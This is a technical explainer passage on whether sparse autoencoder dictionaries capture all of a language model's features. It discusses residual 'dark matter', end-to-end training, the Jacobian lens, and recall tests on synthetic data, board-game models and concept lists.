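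The conversion works because a language model's loss falls predictably as developers train it with more compute. They can plot this curve from a series of similar models, find the point where the loss equals that of the model with the dictionary in place, and read off the training compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original loss is 2.0 and zero ablation raises it to 12.0. A dictionary that recovers 98.2% of that gap leaves a loss of 2.18, an increase of only 0.18. But if a similar model trained with a tenth of the compute also has a loss of 2.18, using the dictionary raises the loss as much as cutting the training compute tenfold.

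The two figures differ so much because zero ablation wrecks the model's performance. Most of the gap between the ablated model and the normal one comes from things even a weak model learns, such as which words are common and which can follow each other. The difference between a good model and a very good one accounts for only the last few percent of the scale. Gao and colleagues therefore warn that a dictionary can score highly even if it explains behaviour very poorly.

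The compute figure doesn't show that GPT-4 with the dictionary would behave like a smaller GPT-4, because two models with the same average loss can have different abilities. The figure also covers a substitution at only one layer, about five-sixths of the way through the network. Few people outside the company that trained a model have the series of similar models needed to draw the curve. Those without one can still report the plain increase in loss, which doesn't depend on an ablation.

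A list that people are supposed to understand can be put to a harder test, which Gao and colleagues tried on GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller model. They described each latent by short patterns of tokens, used those descriptions to predict how active it would be, and ran the model on the predicted values. In the best case, the model did better than a simple table of which token tends to follow which, but it lost most of the performance that the dictionary had preserved. The descriptions of a list's entries can therefore account for much less of a model's behaviour than the list itself does.

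### A direction with high variance and little effect

Within a single type of dictionary, lower squared error tends to go with a smaller change in the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues widened their dictionaries at a fixed L0, the change in predictions fell in a regular way with the squared error. But different types of dictionary with the same squared error changed the predictions by different amounts. Squared error weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, and later layers may make little use of that variation.

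Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore changed what the dictionary trains for. In end-to-end training, the researchers insert the rebuilt activations into the frozen model and penalize the KL divergence between the new outputs and the original ones:

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{y},y) + \phi\sum_i f_i(x)$$

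Here *y* is the model's original output distribution, *ŷ* is its output with the dictionary in place, and *φ* sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. This loss does not require the rebuilt activation to resemble the original. To discourage the dictionary from producing the right output through different computations in the later layers, Braun and colleagues also trained a "downstream" version, which adds a penalty on squared errors in those layers' activations.

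They compared three dictionaries for layer 6 of GPT-2 small, chosen because they did similar damage to the model's loss of 3.139:

| What the dictionary learns to match | L0 | Live latents | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at its own layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Final outputs | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Final outputs and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary dictionary needed about twice as many active latents to get a similar result. Some of its latents must have represented things that matter little for the output.

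The researchers identified some of those latents at layer 10 by plotting the latents of the ordinary and downstream dictionaries on a map that puts similar directions close together. One region held 593 latents from the ordinary dictionary, about 2% of its live latents, and two from the downstream one. The 593 had no obvious theme, but they all pointed partly away from the direction in which the layer's activations vary most. Much of the variance in this direction comes from the first token of each text, where GPT-2 produces enormous activations.

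Braun and colleagues tested whether the direction mattered after the first position by replacing the activation's component along it, at every later position, with the value from another text. The KL divergence was only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 directions they tested this way. The downstream dictionary had kept the direction's value almost perfectly at the first position (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly at the later ones (0.262), where replacing it had made almost no difference.

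The dictionary trained only on outputs has an even wider gap between how much activity and how much behaviour it accounts for. At layer 10, its rebuilt activations after the first position averaged 15% of their original length. At that length, even a rebuilt activation pointing in exactly the right direction would leave 72% of the original's squared length unexplained. Yet this dictionary increased the loss by 0.131, close to the ordinary dictionary's 0.122, because the later layers rescale activations before using them.

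End-to-end training doesn't settle which list is right. The version trained only on outputs learned quite different latents when the random seed changed, and its later-layer activations departed much further from the originals. The downstream version largely avoided both problems. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested importance differently, by nudging activations along latents that were inactive in the text. Nudges along end-to-end latents changed the output no more than nudges along ordinary ones, although they caution that comparing dictionaries with the same L0 may not be fair.

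The more serious drawback for completeness is that, in end-to-end training, a feature's importance depends on the training text. The invented network's password feature had no effect on any ordinary sentence, so nothing in this training would favour keeping it.

### A small component with a large effect

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study by Anthropic, describes the opposite case, where a small part of the activity matters a great deal. It introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which finds directions by their effect on what the model might say.

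A small change to an activation alters the final layer's activations at the same position in the text and at later ones. The researchers average this effect over 1,000 prompts and combine it with the model's last step, which turns final activations into a score for each token in its vocabulary. This gives one direction for each vocabulary token. Nudging an activation along that direction tends to make the model more likely to say the token, now or later. The researchers use the name J-space for the set of activations that can be made by combining a few of these directions.

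The researchers then tested how much of a concept's representation this space contains. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Tell me about" a concept, recorded the activation just before its answer, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a J-space part, which is the closest combination of 16 J-lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance.

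In the main test, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers tried to swap its choice for another item, such as soccer for rugby, by changing one part of the representation at a time. The new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space parts, 5% when they swapped the remainders, scaled to the same size, and 88% when they swapped the pure J-lens directions.

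The method partly guarantees this result, because it selects directions for their effect on the model's words. Scaling both parts to equal length also favours the smaller one, which has 6 to 7% of the variance and is naturally only about a quarter as long as the remainder. Other tests in the study reduce both concerns. In one, the researchers injected a concept and asked the model what it noticed, and the remainder produced few correct reports even at several times the strength.

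The researchers also used questions with an unspoken step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 such questions, swapping the J-space part of the unspoken step changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, though that part held only about 10 to 15% of the variance. Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed. So most of the remainder's effect also passed through the J-space.

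*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) proves that a direction picked out by this kind of averaging may explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance, so there is no general rule that small components matter most. This is possible because the lens depends on how strongly and consistently a change in the activation affects the output, while variance measures how much the activation changes.

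Which parts are important also depends on the task. When the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token over a wide band of layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements hardly changed, and the model's top prediction stayed the same at most positions in ordinary text. A list that omitted the J-space could therefore do well on the standard measures, explaining over 90% of the variance and preserving most predictions on ordinary text, even though a model limited to the listed parts would lose much of its ability to reason silently.

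Shi and colleagues point out that the study didn't check whether the activations an SAE rebuilds still contain the J-space component, so we don't know whether actual dictionaries omit it. They also note that the experiments used proprietary models and that they found no independent replication. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that on GPT-2 small and medium, an older and simpler method of reading tokens from activations beat the J-lens at all but one of 34 layers. That is a reason for caution about small models, but it doesn't test the result about variance.

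### Whether reconstruction errors do unusual harm

An early experiment on GPT-2 small suggested that an SAE's errors do a lot of damage for their size. Replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than replacing it with a random point the same distance from the original. Lee and Heimersheim write that this puzzled researchers, who called the errors "pathological". If an SAE missed only unimportant detail, its errors should do little damage for their size, so SAEs seemed to be systematically missing something the model needed.

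Lee and Heimersheim argued that the random points were a poor comparison. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, whereas a random step is equally likely to go in any direction. Much of a random step is therefore in directions the model barely uses. An earlier attempt to fix this took steps from the original activation towards another one, but this also subtracts some of the original activation, which does extra damage.

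They tried two new baselines on about 2 million tokens. One was a step along the difference between two other real activations. The other used two artificial activations with the same pattern of variation as real ones. Both changed the predictions much more than fully random steps of the same length, and their effects were usually closer to that of the SAE's errors. At layer 6, the effect of one baseline matched that of the errors almost exactly. The paper's abstract concludes that the errors are "no longer pathologically high". The main text is more cautious, because the match varied considerably from layer to layer and they could not explain why.

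*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gives some support to the milder view. The researchers moved an activation step by step towards a target and noted where the model's response changed fastest. This was at about step 41 when the target was a real activation or its rebuilt version, and at about step 52 when the target was random. However, they found a small, consistent shift for the rebuilt versions, which they took as a sign of some lost information.

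The better baseline removes the reason to think that SAE errors are uniquely harmful, but they still do harm. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two real activations is a mixture of added and removed features. An SAE error that does as much damage as such a difference is comparable to giving the model the wrong features, and much worse than noise that barely affects it. The unexplained variance therefore can't be dismissed as noise just because it is small.

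## Finding out what the unexplained remainder consists of

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. How incomplete the list is depends on what that remainder consists of.

Researchers call the remainder "dark matter". The phrase originally had a narrower meaning. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah used it for features too rare for a dictionary to find. A dictionary had found about 13 million features in Claude, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah assumed at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggested that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary.

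A few months later, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) used the phrase for the reconstruction residual, which is now its usual meaning. The two kinds of dark matter can differ greatly in size, because rare features add very little variance. Suppose that 60 equally strong features are active on an average token. A feature of that strength active on one token in ten million then contributes about one part in 600 million of the activations' squared length, and six million such features would together make up only 1% of it. A small residual could therefore hide most of the features Olah had in mind.

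### Splitting the residual in two

Engels and colleagues asked how much of the residual they could predict from the activation with a linear map, which multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix *B* and adds a constant vector *a*. They chose *B* and *a* to make the average squared error of the prediction as small as possible, and then split the residual:

$$x-\hat{x} = \underbrace{(Bx+a)}_{\text{linear part}} + \underbrace{(x-\hat{x}) - (Bx+a)}_{\text{nonlinear part}}$$

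A small example shows why this split might be informative. Suppose a network has two features, A and B, whose directions are at right angles, and the dictionary has a latent only for A. A's strength is 0, 1 or 2, equally often. The latent is inactive when the strength is 1, so the dictionary reconstructs the three strengths as 0, 0 and 2.

In B's direction, the residual always equals the strength of B, so a linear map can predict it perfectly by copying that coordinate from the activation. In A's direction, the residual is 0, 1 and 0 when the strength of A is 0, 1 and 2. The best straight-line fit to these values is flat, at 1/3, and explains none of the variance. So the missing feature ends up in the linear part of the residual, and the mistake about a known feature ends up in the nonlinear part.

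Splitting a residual into linear and nonlinear parts doesn't cleanly separate missing features from other errors. If a dictionary returned every activation scaled down to 90%, the residual would be a tenth of the activation, so it would be linear in the activation even though no feature was missing. And when features overlap in superposition, a linear map can't fully separate the missing ones from the rest, so some of the missing features' contribution may end up in the nonlinear part.

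Engels and colleagues applied the method to public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, two families of language models with downloadable weights. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped roughly the first 200 tokens of each, where activations are easier for dictionaries to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted the linear maps on 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

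Between 15 and 72% of the variance in the residual itself could be predicted, depending on the dictionary, with a lower share for wider dictionaries and those with more active latents. A weighted sum of the activation's entries explained 70 to 95% of the variation in the residual's size, meaning its squared length, though it worked less well in the first and last few layers.

A linear sum can predict the residual's squared length exactly if the residual consists of missing features at right angles to each other, each either absent or present with a fixed strength *s*. Each feature present adds *s*² to the squared length, and a sum that gives weight *s* to that feature's direction also adds *s* × *s*. We would therefore expect high predictability if the residual were largely a sum of sparse features that the dictionary hasn't learned.

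Tokens that a small dictionary rebuilt badly were mostly the ones a larger dictionary rebuilt badly too, and multiplying the sizes of the small dictionary's residuals by a single number predicted the sizes of the larger one's well. On individual tokens, the linear part of the residual shrank as the dictionary grew, but the nonlinear part stayed about the same.

### What the curve implies for wider dictionaries

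For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the public dictionaries range from about 16,000 to a million latents. Engels and colleagues took those with an L0 of about 60 and fitted a curve to the fraction of variance unexplained at width *W*:

$$\mathrm{FVU}(W) = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

The second term halves only when the dictionary becomes about nine times as wide. The nonlinear part was roughly constant at 0.122. Subtracting this from the fitted constant leaves 0.064 for a linear part that doesn't shrink either.

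| Width | Shrinking part | Constant linear part | Nonlinear part | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.31 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.25 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.22 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.19 |

Engels and colleagues interpret the shrinking part as features the dictionary has not learned, because only that part shrinks when the dictionary has more latents. On that reading, missing features account for about 40% of the residual in the smallest dictionary and 15% in the largest.

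If the constant is real, no dictionary at this L0, however wide, could explain more than about 81% of the variance. The list could then include every sparse feature in the layer and still be a poor account of the layer's activity.

The fit doesn't prove that such a floor exists, though. As Shi and colleagues point out, the constant comes from extending the curve beyond the measured widths. A curve that flattens for a while and then keeps falling could look much the same over the widths that were measured. The nonlinear part was flat in middle layers, but it fell somewhat with width at layers 9 and 31 of the same model, although there were few dictionaries to compare at those layers.

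The constant also depends on how many latents may be active. Gao and colleagues had earlier been surprised to find that adding a constant greatly improved their own fits. In their formula for GPT-4, which accounts for both width and L0, the constant falls from about 0.20 with 32 active latents to 0.16 with 512.

Gao and colleagues suggested that the activations might contain some unstructured noise, and they trained dictionaries on pure random noise to see how the error would scale with width. The fitted exponent was about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small, so a dictionary ten times as wide reduces the error by 9% for noise and by 45% for the activations. Noise in the activations would therefore add an almost constant amount to the error as dictionaries get wider. If the trend continued, that amount would still approach zero, so noise would cause a very slow decline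 rather than a hard limit.

No floor on the residual can hold for dictionaries of every width, because the infinitely wide and useless dictionary described earlier leaves no residual. Researchers need to know whether the residual at practical widths contains anything that belongs on the list.

### Missing features, dense structure and fitting errors

Engels and colleagues propose that the residual is the sum of three things:

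$$x-\hat{x} = \text{missing features} + \text{dense structure} + \text{errors in the listed features}$$

Dense structure is anything in the activation that isn't a sparse sum of directions. It could be noise, or information that the network stores nonlinearly. Features that trace a curve may also leave an error when a dictionary approximates them with directions, though a finer set of directions can reduce this error.

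To check whether their method could tell these apart, they made artificial activations from a dictionary's own outputs, so they knew every feature. They hid some latents to imitate missing features, and added noise either to the activations to imitate dense structure or to the reconstructions to imitate errors. Their estimates closely followed the amounts they had added, with a correlation of 0.98 for dense structure and 0.90 for errors.

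But in a second check, which used activations built from 100,000 random directions instead, the method's estimates were wrong even without noise. Whether the method works therefore depends on how the features are arranged, and nobody knows whether a model's missing features are arranged like the ones its dictionary has found.

The researchers also compared the linear and nonlinear parts by training a new dictionary on each. They used the parts from a dictionary with about 16,000 latents, for which the two were similar in size. The new dictionary for the nonlinear part left 0.59 of the variance unexplained, and the one for the linear part left 0.54. A language model then wrote descriptions of the new latents and used them to predict where each latent would be active. It did about 5 percentage points better on latents from the linear part. The size of the nonlinear part was also harder to predict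 from the activation.

These results all suggest that the linear part contains more missing features than the nonlinear part, but the differences are modest. A dictionary could still rebuild 41% of the nonlinear part, so that part may contain features too. Leaving it out also harms the model's predictions. When the researchers added either part back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size.

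*Errors in the listed features* could come from the encoder, which might choose the wrong latents or give them the wrong strengths even when the dictionary has the right directions. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary's directions but replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, which searches for a better combination of the same number of latents. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. So a poor choice among the existing latents is not the main cause of the unexplained variance, unless the search missed much better combinations.

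A better encoder can also lower the error without improving the list. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial benchmark on which encoders of a related kind rebuilt activations well but recovered the true features poorly. These encoders used the overlap between features to fit the activations with the wrong directions.

Shrinkage is another possible fitting error. The sparsity penalty in the standard loss favors low activity, so it pushes the strengths of active latents below their correct values, as in the toy dictionary where every active latent was 0.5 too low. Newer designs, including those that Engels and colleagues studied, largely avoid this. Reconstructions from the Gemma dictionaries were still about 10% shorter than the originals, but shrinking an activation evenly by 10% creates an error with only 0.1², or 1%, of the activation's squared length. If shrinkage explained the linear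 part, the predicted residual would also point the same way as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the measured similarity was about 0.5.

*Dense structure* remains a plausible explanation for the part of the linear error that doesn't shrink. Engels and colleagues suggest giving dictionaries a separate channel for it, which would let a few directions be active all the time without counting against the sparsity limit. An inventory would then have two sections, one for sparse features and one for whatever the channel carries, and researchers would still have to explain the second.

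Dictionaries already capture some dense structure in a different form. Dictionaries for Gemma 2 include latents that are active on 10 to 50% of tokens, often in pairs that point in opposite directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) explains these pairs mathematically. A latent can't be negative, so a quantity that varies in both directions along a line needs one latent for each side of its middle value. Two entries on the list can therefore represent a single quantity in the network. Such pairs can't capture noise spread over thousands of dimensions, because each activation would need a huge number of active latents.

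### Using earlier layers and narrower text

Engels and colleagues tried to reduce the nonlinear part with information from earlier in the network. An activation in layer 20 is the sum of the previous layer's activation and what layer 20's components add to it, so dictionaries for those terms might capture something that the layer's own dictionary misses. The outputs of these dictionaries predicted only 4 to 14% of the nonlinear part and 6 to 10% of the whole residual, though this may still help researchers trace a circuit through the errors.

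The layer's own reconstruction predicted much more of the nonlinear part, about 50%, but this is less impressive because the two are related by definition. The nonlinear part is what remains after subtracting the reconstruction and the linear prediction from the activation.

Training on a narrower range of text has reduced the residual more. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 only on medical questions and answers, using about 195,000 examples. These dictionaries explained roughly 15 to 20% more variance at every L0 than the general-purpose dictionaries for the same layer, and preserved more of the model's predictions. The residual was smaller, and a linear map could predict less of it.

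This fits the idea that much of the linear part consists of rare features. Medical features are rare in general text, so learning them does little to reduce a general dictionary's average error. They are common in a collection of medical questions, and the same number of latents can cover many more of them there. The medical dictionaries had latents for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the hair cells of the ear. Several of the latents that the researchers list from a general dictionary respond to ordinary words such as "often", "used" and "get".

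However, the medical dictionaries have an advantage on the kind of text they learned from. O'Neill and colleagues trained each one on 49 million tokens from a collection of about 50 million, which leaves little new text for testing. A residual also remained, and it was more nonlinear than before, so the results don't establish their conclusion that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires.

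To cover a whole model with specialist dictionaries, researchers would also need one for every domain the model has learned, and they would have to know that their list of domains was complete.

### What the best possible dictionary would leave out

Even a dictionary that minimizes the training loss perfectly can leave a feature in the residual, because the loss penalizes activity and omitting the feature can lower it. Dorrell works out when this can happen.

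Suppose that a residual contains one missing feature. Let *s* be its strength minus its average strength, σ² the variance of that strength, and θ the angle between its direction and that of some latent on the list. The dictionary can be optimal only if every latent satisfies

$$-\frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}\,\max s \;\le\; \cos\theta \;\le\; -\frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}\,\min s$$

The maximum and minimum are over the inputs on which that latent is inactive, and λ is half the penalty weight in the loss given earlier. If a latent breaks the condition, changing its activity to capture some of the missing feature would reduce the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

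For example, suppose a missing feature has strength 1 on 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest, and λ is 0.1. Then *s* is 0.9 when the feature is present and −0.1 when it is absent, and σ² is 0.09. A latent for an unrelated feature is inactive on some inputs with the missing feature and on some without it, so its cosine with the missing direction can be anything from −1 to 0.11. The dictionary can therefore leave the feature out as long as no latent points noticeably towards it. A heavier penalty widens this range and lets the dictionary leave out more.

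The result is different if one feature is a special case of another. Suppose the missing feature is "labrador" and the dictionary has a latent for "dog". Whenever the "dog" latent is inactive, there is no labrador either, so *s* is always −0.1 and both limits are 0.11. The cosine must then be exactly 0.11, so the "dog" latent must tilt slightly towards "labrador". The list therefore lacks one feature and has a slightly wrong direction for another. A researcher who looked only for missing features would overlook the wrong direction.

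The same theory shows that adding latents can't always remove the remainder. Once every activation's residual has length λ or less, another latent can't reduce the loss, because the penalty for using it would outweigh the improvement. An activation within λ of the dictionary's fixed offset activates no latents. A weak signal can therefore stay off the list permanently, even if later layers use it.

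Dorrell's condition also makes it easy to check a dictionary on new kinds of text, because it requires no knowledge of the true features. Dorrell applied it to GPT-2 small dictionaries trained on web pages and found clear violations on computer code. The worst involved latents that respond to formatting or unusual characters on web pages but to blank space in code. The residual on code therefore contained structure that a dictionary trained on code could usefully have captured. This check can show that a list no longer fits, but only for the inputs someone tries.

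The theory describes perfect solutions to an idealized problem, and trained dictionaries may fall well short of them. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 dictionaries on artificial data in which some features occur only together with others. In a simple case with two such features, the best possible dictionary is known to merge them. None of the 200 dictionaries merged the features, and none recovered all the true features. They all rebuilt the activations with almost no residual, but with about ten times as many active latents as there were active features. Most latents didn't match any true feature. The typical latent had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest one, below the 0.95 required for a match.

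## Testing the list against parts that are already known

In Plascencia's artificial data, dictionaries rebuilt the activations almost perfectly even though most of their latents matched no true feature. A more direct test than reconstruction is to measure the list's recall, which is the share of some set of already known parts that appears on the list.

### How to measure recall

The test has four steps:

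1. Choose the known items, such as a set of languages.
2. Check that the network represents each one, usually by training a probe to read it from the activations. If the network has no representation of Welsh, a dictionary shouldn't lose marks for lacking it.
3. Set a rule for when a latent matches an item.
4. Count the items that have a match.

The third step has a large effect on the result. In artificial data, researchers know each feature's direction and can compare it with the latents' directions. In a real network they usually know only which inputs contain the item, so they compare those inputs with the ones that activate the latent. A latent's precision is the share of its active cases that contain the item, and its sensitivity is the share of the item's cases in which it is active. The F1 score combines the two:

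$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the latent is never active when the item is present.

Suppose that researchers have 1,000 texts, with 100 each in French, German, Spanish and Italian, and that the dictionary has four relevant latents:

- Latent A is active on 95 of the French texts and 5 texts in other languages, so its F1 for French is 0.95.
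- Latent B is active on 50 of the German texts and nothing else, so its F1 for German is 0.67.
- Latent C is active on 45 of the other German texts and nothing else, so its F1 for German is 0.62.
- Latent D is active on all the Spanish and Italian texts and nothing else, so its F1 for each of those languages is 0.67.

The same dictionary can then have a recall anywhere from 25% to 100%:

| Matching rule | Languages found | Recall |
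|---|---|---|
| One latent with an F1 of at least 0.9 | French | 25% |
| Any group of latents with a combined F1 of at least 0.9 | French, German | 50% |
| One latent with an F1 of at least 0.6, used for only one language | French, German, and either Spanish or Italian | 75% |
| One latent with an F1 of at least 0.6, used for any number of languages | All four | 100% |

Under the loosest rule, Spanish and Italian both count as found, although nothing in the dictionary distinguishes them. But the strictest rule counts German as missing, although latents B and C together identify it very well.

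Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use a rule of the second kind for image models. They pick the latent that best fits a concept, set aside the examples it covers, and repeat with the remaining examples until another latent no longer improves the F1 score. This consistently found better matches than allowing only one latent per concept. It also makes chance matches more likely, because there are more combinations to choose from.

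### Planted features in artificial data

Researchers who generate the activations themselves can skip the probe, because they know exactly which features are there. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the researchers made activations with 100 entries each from 3,200 random directions, about 20 of which were present at a time. They gave each dictionary the correct values, 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, which nobody knows for a real network.

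The tests covered four designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number per input. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. Matryoshka requires the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the activation by itself, so general features tend to end up there.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the planted directions. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The problem was hard, with 32 features per dimension, but TopK's result shows it was solvable.

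In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Explained variance alone would give no reason to prefer any of the dictionaries, even though TopK's contained about five times as many of the true features as the others.

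TopK's success depends on how many latents it keeps active. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment with 128 planted features in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active latents but 23.4% with 50. TopK's lead over other designs also seems confined to artificial data. On activations from Gemma 2, TopK dictionaries did not stand out from partly random versions of themselves any more than the other designs did.

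*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with features that are related to each other. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features belong to trees in which a more specific feature can be present only if its parent is, as "labrador" requires "dog". Some features also tend to occur together.

None of the trained dictionaries recovered the features perfectly. Latents from the best design, Matryoshka, had an average F1 of about 0.88 for the features they matched best. Probes trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information that the dictionaries failed to isolate.

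Matching Pursuit, the design with the best reconstruction, recovered the features poorly. It chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. Like the related encoders mentioned earlier, it was exploiting the overlaps to improve its reconstruction.

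*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tested its four designs on this benchmark, where Matryoshka did worst and TopK best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, and the two studies measured recovery differently, so the ranking of designs is less certain than their shared finding that dictionaries with similar reconstruction can differ greatly in recovery. In *Sanity Checks*, TopK with 20 active latents and BatchTopK with 100 each explained 89 to 90% of the variance, but the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK.

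A high score on this benchmark doesn't mean that a list is complete, either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend dictionaries of 4,096 latents, because they expect real dictionaries to have fewer latents than the network has features. Their main measure of recovery pairs each latent with a different feature and averages the similarity over the pairs, so it shows whether the listed latents are right but leaves out any unpaired features. A dictionary with 4,096 perfect latents would score 100% while missing the other 12,288 features, three-quarters of the total.

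Artificial data is most useful for ruling designs out. It satisfies the assumptions behind dictionaries, because every feature is a direction and every activation is a sum of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a design that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a language model. Even a design that works on artificial data might fail on a language model, because the model's features may be arranged differently.

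### Chess and Othello

Board games fall between artificial data and ordinary text, because the network is a real one but researchers can look up the facts it needs to track. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used a small language model trained on 16 million human chess games and another trained on 20 million random games of Othello. Both models were given only lists of moves, not board positions. The chess model still predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and earlier researchers had used linear probes to read the positions of the pieces from both models' activations.

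The main reference list for chess has 768 entries, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. The one for Othello has 128. For chess the team also listed strategic facts, such as whether a piece is pinned. They then trained over 500 dictionaries for each game and scored them by coverage:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{i,\,t}\ F_1(i,t;\,g)$$

*G* is the reference list, *g* is one fact on it, and *i* is a latent. The threshold *t* is the share of its maximum strength that a latent must reach to count as active. For each fact, the researchers take the best F1 score of any latent, then average these scores over all the facts. In the language example, this average would be 0.74.

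Coverage doesn't show how many facts the dictionary has found. A score of 0.5 could mean that half the facts have a perfectly matching latent and the rest have no match, or that every fact has a mediocre match. A useless latent can also score well on a common fact. If a piece is still on its starting square in 80% of positions, a latent that is always active has an F1 of 0.89 for that fact.

A comparison with an untrained network shows how much of the score is of this kind. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, the team's own summary, reports that dictionaries for the trained models had much better coverage than dictionaries for copies of the models with random weights. This is good evidence that the dictionaries captured something the models learned. But for Othello, the raw neurons of the same layer also did quite well without a dictionary, so a list of neurons would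 already have included some of the board.

A second measure tests how well many latents together can reconstruct the board. The researchers used 1,000 games to find every latent that was at least 95% precise for some fact, meaning the fact was true in at least 95% of the positions where the latent was active. They then used these latents to reconstruct the board in 1,000 new games. A latent for a common arrangement of several pieces can help even if it misses most of the positions in which each piece appears. The best dictionaries reached an F1 of 0.85 for chess and 0.95 for Othello.

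Linear probes did better than the dictionaries. Probes are trained on the right answers, so the comparison is unfair as a contest between methods, but it is still useful for judging completeness. A probe's success shows that the activations contain the information, so a list that doesn't reveal it is missing something.

Researchers can also run the test in reverse by counting the latents that the reference list can explain. Zhang (2026) did this in a master's thesis on a model of Othello with a 6×6 board. Zhang wrote a set of true-or-false statements about the game and looked for simple combinations of them that predict when each latent is active. For 58.1% of the latents in the first layer, a combination did this with an F1 above 0.99. The other latents might be errors, or they might respond to something that the model tracks and the reference list omits. Studying them is one of the few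 ways that this kind of test can lead to a part nobody expected.

### Everyday concepts

For ordinary language, researchers have to choose a subject with an agreed list of items, such as the London boroughs. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had features for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs.

Templeton and colleagues could check precision fairly well by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text that activated a latent fitted its description. They had more difficulty measuring sensitivity, which requires finding all the text that *should* activate the latent. The matching rule for such concepts could therefore count a latent as one for Camden even if it responds to only some mentions of Camden. If many of the matched latents were like this, 60% would overstate how well the dictionary covers the boroughs.

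A narrow task allows a stricter reference. Makelov and colleagues studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". The attributes that matter are the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first. The researchers used labelled sentences to build a dictionary for these attributes, and confirmed that they could use it to explain and control the model's behaviour on the task. They then compared ordinary SAEs with this reference dictionary.

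The SAEs contained interpretable latents for the task but were less effective for controlling the model. When an activation carried two attributes of slightly different strength, an SAE tended to learn only the stronger one, even though the model used both. SAEs also often split an attribute with only two possible values across many latents with no clear meaning. Both errors occurred in simple artificial models too, so they are probably not specific to this task.

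The first error matters for completeness because a missing attribute may be common or important. The second makes recall harder to interpret because the dictionary may contain the information without having an entry that a person would recognise.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a useful dictionary can score too low against a reference based on concepts people find natural if it divides the task differently. So they also tested whether editing a few latents could change the model's answer as intended, whatever those latents meant.

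### Scores that random directions can match

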